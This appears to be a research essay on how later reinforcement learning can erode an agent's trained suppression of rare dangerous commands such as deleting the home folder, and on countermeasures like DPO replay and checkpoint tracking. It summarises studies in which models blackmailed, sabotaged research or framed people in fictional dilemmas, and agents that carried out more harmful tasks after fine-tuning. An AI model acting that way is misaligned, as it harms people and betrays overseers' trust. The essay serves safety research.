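Suppose a developer trains an agent on planted examples until the probability that it deletes the home folder with `rm -rf "$HOME"` falls from one in a million to one in a billion, then resumes ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The agent almost never runs the command during this later training, so nothing there directly keeps it rare, and the earlier suppression has made the on-policy correction a thousand times weaker. Meanwhile, updates for other tasks change weights that also affect how likely the deletion is.

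### How other tasks change the deletion's probability

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives how an update in one situation changes a model's outputs in another. Part of the effect comes from the vector $h$ that summarises the text so far. Suppose a rollout with advantage $A$ contains the token $y$ in situation $s'$. With a small learning rate $\eta$, this part changes the logit of any token $v$ in another situation $s$ by

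$$\Delta z_v(s)=\eta A\,(h_s\cdot h_{s'})\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y]-\pi(v\mid s')\big).$$

This is the usual softmax update multiplied by the similarity of the two situations. Tomihari found that different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Rewarding a token in one situation therefore tends to raise the same token's logit in many others.

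For example, some training tasks might reward the agent for copying a file to `"$HOME"`. If the vectors have equal length and a similarity of 0.6, each update that raises that token's logit by 0.1 in the copying tasks also raises it by 0.06 when the agent is choosing what to delete. About 150 such updates would cancel a ten-thousandfold suppression. These increases shrink once the agent reliably writes `"$HOME"` in the copying tasks, and the rest of Tomihari's formula can add to them or offset them.

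Random drift in the deletion's log-probability during later training raises the average risk even when the drift averages zero. If the change in each situation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the deletion's average probability rises by a factor of $e^{9/2}$, about 90, because the situations where it becomes more likely add far more probability than the others lose.

Reinforcement learning may also help by widening the lead of the agent's top choice over the alternatives. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked the leading candidates for each token while GRPO trained models on mathematics, and found that the top candidate's lead grew. If the agent's top choice is safe, the same sharpening would make the deletion rarer. Sharpening equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 would reduce its probability from one in a billion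 to about six in a trillion. But the second- and third-ranked candidates in a mathematics answer are far more likely than a one-in-a-billion command, and nobody seems to have measured whether reinforcement learning makes such a command rarer or more common overall.

### The deletion's share of the KL penalty

A KL penalty would hardly register the deletion's return. Suppose its probability rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The KL divergence from the safety-trained model in that situation is then

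$$10^{-5}\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-9}}-10^{-5}\approx 0.00008,$$

or roughly 0.0001. The last term comes from the slightly lower probability of everything else. If every use involved this situation, ten million uses would bring about 100 deletions, where before there was a 1% chance of even one.

With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for this change is 0.00000008. If a completed task earns a reward of 1, completing one more task in every twelve million would offset it. A seemingly small divergence of 0.1 would allow the probability of the deletion to reach 0.7%.

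The protection is probably even weaker in practice, because training measures the divergence only on its own tasks. If those tasks never lead to the dangerous situation, the deletion can return without raising the measured divergence. Even if they do, training code usually estimates the divergence from the tokens the model samples, and most runs won't sample the deletion.

Other measures of drift are more sensitive than KL divergence to the deletion's return. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that a model's safety rate can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, the measure used in chi-squared preference optimization. When the deletion rate rises to one in 100,000, this divergence is 0.1, over a thousand times the KL divergence. But the bound then allows the safety rate to change by up to 32 percentage points, which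 is far too loose to rule out that rise.

### Agents that became less safe

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate harmless demonstrations of web browsing and coding. They gave each model harmful tasks before and after this training, and the table shows how often it carried them out.

| Model | Harmful web tasks | Harmful code tasks |
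|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 63.3% → 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 58.3% → 86.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 30.1% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not tested | 50.2% → 77.8% |

Some of this increase comes from greater competence, since an agent that browses better also completes more harmful browsing tasks. The share of harmful web tasks that Qwen carried out quadrupled, even though its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. Llama's refusal rate, however, fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. Its refusals of web tasks had always begun with "I cannot", and the training made such openings less likely and openings that start the task more likely.

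Hahm and colleagues used imitation learning, so the closest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025). In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, they used PPO and GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. The trained models refused ordinary harmful requests about as firmly as before. Qwen scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for the original model.

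The difference appeared when the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, with the safety of the trained models' queries up to 69.6% lower than that of the original models. Asked about money laundering, the original Qwen made one safe search and stopped, while the trained version made three harmful searches, each about a different step. Over 200 training steps, the queries became less safe as the answers became more accurate, despite a KL penalty (coefficient 0.001).

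Yang, Padarha and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is higher for queries that closely match the request. The erosion therefore went in a particular direction, and a standard refusal test would have missed it. They ran each configuration only once, but the pattern held across model sizes, both algorithms and two search setups. They did not test other tools, such as code execution.

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent effect. They compared training on ordinary questions alone with training that mixed in harmful requests and rewarded safe, helpful replies. The middle three columns show the share of harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests, and the last column shows accuracy on a trivia test.

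| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| PPO, questions only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| GRPO, questions only | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| PPO, mixed | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |
| GRPO, mixed | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 53.7% |

PPO on questions alone made the agent more harmful, but GRPO made it somewhat less harmful, so capability training doesn't always erode safety. Yang, Padarha and colleagues had found GRPO the worse of the two. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhan and colleagues gave GRPO a stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, and an extra loss that discourages falls in likelihood.

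### Cases where safety held up

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The share of harmful chat answers fell by 3 percentage points on average, while it rose by 25 points in models trained by imitation. But after reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 15.7% of the largest set of test prompts, up from 9.9%, though its rates on the four smaller sets barely changed. The average fell partly because a mathematics model dropped from 62.6% to 38.0% on the same large set.

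Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than imitation did. Their measures of those abilities included two safety tests. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons, but imitation caused much less forgetting when the model regenerated its training examples at the start of each epoch.

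*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets. This fits with the other results, since on-policy training tends to stay close to the original model even without a KL penalty. But the paper measures forgetting as a fall in average performance. A command that a model issues one time in a billion could become 10,000 times more likely without changing the model's score on a thousand safety prompts.

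### Anthropic's experiments with Claude

The best evidence that safety training can last comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of cases.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant never misbehaved. The model's rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated transcripts with extra instructions telling the assistant, for example, to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant explained its ethical reasons more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. A training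 set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, even though in these the *user* faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. This set also improved results on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on dilemmas close to the test had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who suppresses a list of dangerous commands and then tests the agent on similar ones could likewise mistake good test results for safe behaviour in other situations.

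Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains would last by putting four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Three had first learned from synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and those three kept their advantage throughout. However, the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it reinforced the earlier training instead of competing with it. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5. This is encouraging because those models presumably also received a lot of capability training, but Anthropic changed other parts of their training too.

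### Broad habits and suppressed commands

OpenAI has tested broad positive training alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. Compared with a model trained on only the usual data with the same compute, this model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The reward mattered more than the conversation topics, since rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gain.

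The researchers then trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of the beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

A broad habit could last longer than the suppression of a command because the agent keeps using the habit. Suppose an agent prints the target folder before 99% of its deletions and always stops if the folder is wrong. If it picks the wrong folder one time in 10,000, it makes a disastrous deletion one time in a million. If it began skipping the check 10% of the time instead of 1%, that rate would rise tenfold. A hundred test deletions would probably reveal the extra skipping, but detecting the rise by counting disastrous deletions would take hundreds of thousands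 of attempts.

The agent also samples the habit of printing the folder during later reinforcement learning, so the reward can maintain or weaken it. If printing the folder takes an extra step and the reward favours speed, on-policy training will steadily remove the check. Reward at least cannot directly weaken the suppression of a command until the agent starts to sample that command.

It's unclear how far the Anthropic results apply to accidental deletions. Their test cases involve choices the model reasons about, and better values may do little for an agent that wrongly believes `HOME` points to a temporary folder. No one appears to have published an experiment that suppresses a rare tool call, continues with ordinary reinforcement learning and then measures the call's probability. There also appears to be no published comparison of suppression with training a broad habit under the same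 later training.

### Replaying the negative examples

One countermeasure is to keep some of the preference pairs in later training. The pairs need a separate loss such as DPO, because the importance ratios and clipping in PPO and GRPO could cancel their effect. With $\beta=0.1$ and the safety-trained model as the reference, DPO initially pushes the deletion's logit down with a gradient of 0.05. The gradient rises to about 0.07 if the deletion has become 10,000 times more likely since the safety training and the chosen action is as likely as before.

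The push therefore stays fairly steady however far the deletion's logit has drifted. If other tasks raise that logit by 0.001 per update, one full-size DPO update in every fifty would hold it in place, or one in every five if they raise it by 0.01. Replaying pairs when there is no drift would keep lowering the probability of the agent's other options, so a developer might replay a pair only when the rejected call's probability rises above a ceiling, such as one in 100 million.

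Nobody seems to have tested this on rare tool calls. *SafeSearch* comes closest. It trained models on 91,000 examples, about 12,000 of which were harmful requests. This cut harmful answers by over 90% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. But the model wrote a new response to each request and a judge scored it, so the method depended on the model failing fairly often. The results were also weaker for a 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of WildTeaming requests.

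Yang, Padarha and colleagues tested a different kind of reminder that needs no harmful examples during reinforcement learning. Before training, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful searches from harmless ones. They then reduced the reward whenever a query's activations pointed in the harmful direction. The activations for about 10% of Qwen's harmless queries pointed slightly that way, which was enough for the penalty to work. It restored the original level of search safety within 200 steps, with little loss of accuracy, while a penalty on a random direction had no effect.

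The penalty could suit rare actions because it changes the model through actions the model does sample. But a developer would need a direction that separates wiping the wrong folder from ordinary cleanup, and that direction may not exist if the agent doesn't realise the folder is wrong.

### Changing the reference model or the order of training

Using the safety-trained model as the reference is sensible, since a KL penalty towards the older model would pull the deletion's probability back up slightly. Plaut used the safety-trained model as the reference in the ToolEmu study, and 84% of the safety gain persisted after later training. But that training was DPO, not reinforcement learning, and the study didn't test the original model as the reference for comparison. The KL calculation suggests that the choice of reference would make very little difference to an action with a probability of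 one in a billion.

Doing safety training last avoids the problem until someone trains the model again. It can also undo earlier training, as it did to the helpfulness training in Plaut's study. Zhan and colleagues mixed safety and helpfulness training from the start because earlier research had found that a final safety stage often makes models less useful.

Training may continue after the developer's last stage, because companies fine-tune models for their own purposes. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless data, which made both models carry out harmful tasks more often.

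### Tracking dangerous calls at each checkpoint

A developer can keep measuring the log-probabilities of dangerous calls throughout later training, using a fixed set of situations that each end just before such a call. Suppose a deletion starts at a suppressed probability of one in a billion, and its log-probability rises by 0.01 per step. The probability will reach one in 100,000 after about 920 steps, so a developer who measures it every 100 steps will see the rise nine times before then. At that point, 10,000 test rollouts would have less than a 10% chance of showing even one deletion.

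Researchers have used parts of this method. Peng, Ren and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of unsampled tokens, and Yang, Padarha and colleagues tested search safety at successive checkpoints. No published study appears to have tracked a held-out set of dangerous tool calls during reinforcement learning.

Safety benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing agents' actions. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that fine-tuning on agent transcripts lowered scores on four general safety benchmarks by similar amounts, whether the transcripts were harmless or came from models told to misbehave. Only tests of the agents' actions distinguished the resulting models. Removing the harmful actions from the transcripts didn't eliminate the misalignment, so screening later training data for dangerous commands isn't enough to keep that training from eroding the suppression.

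The developer should track different calls from the ones it replays. Otherwise, replay could keep the probability of `rm -rf "$HOME"` at one in a billion while a Python script that empties the same folder becomes more likely, and the developer would not notice. Some of the tracked calls should therefore cause the same harm as the replayed ones by different methods, and some should come from situations unlike any in the safety data.

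If the probabilities start to climb, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint or train more gently, for example with a lower learning rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some evidence that these measures can preserve most of the capability. When models learned to write insecure code, they mastered the task before they became misaligned on unrelated questions, so stopping early avoided the misalignment. For GPT-4o, a learning rate of 3% of the original eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. However, those models learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, capability may improve at the same time as the erosion occurs, as it did in the search agents.
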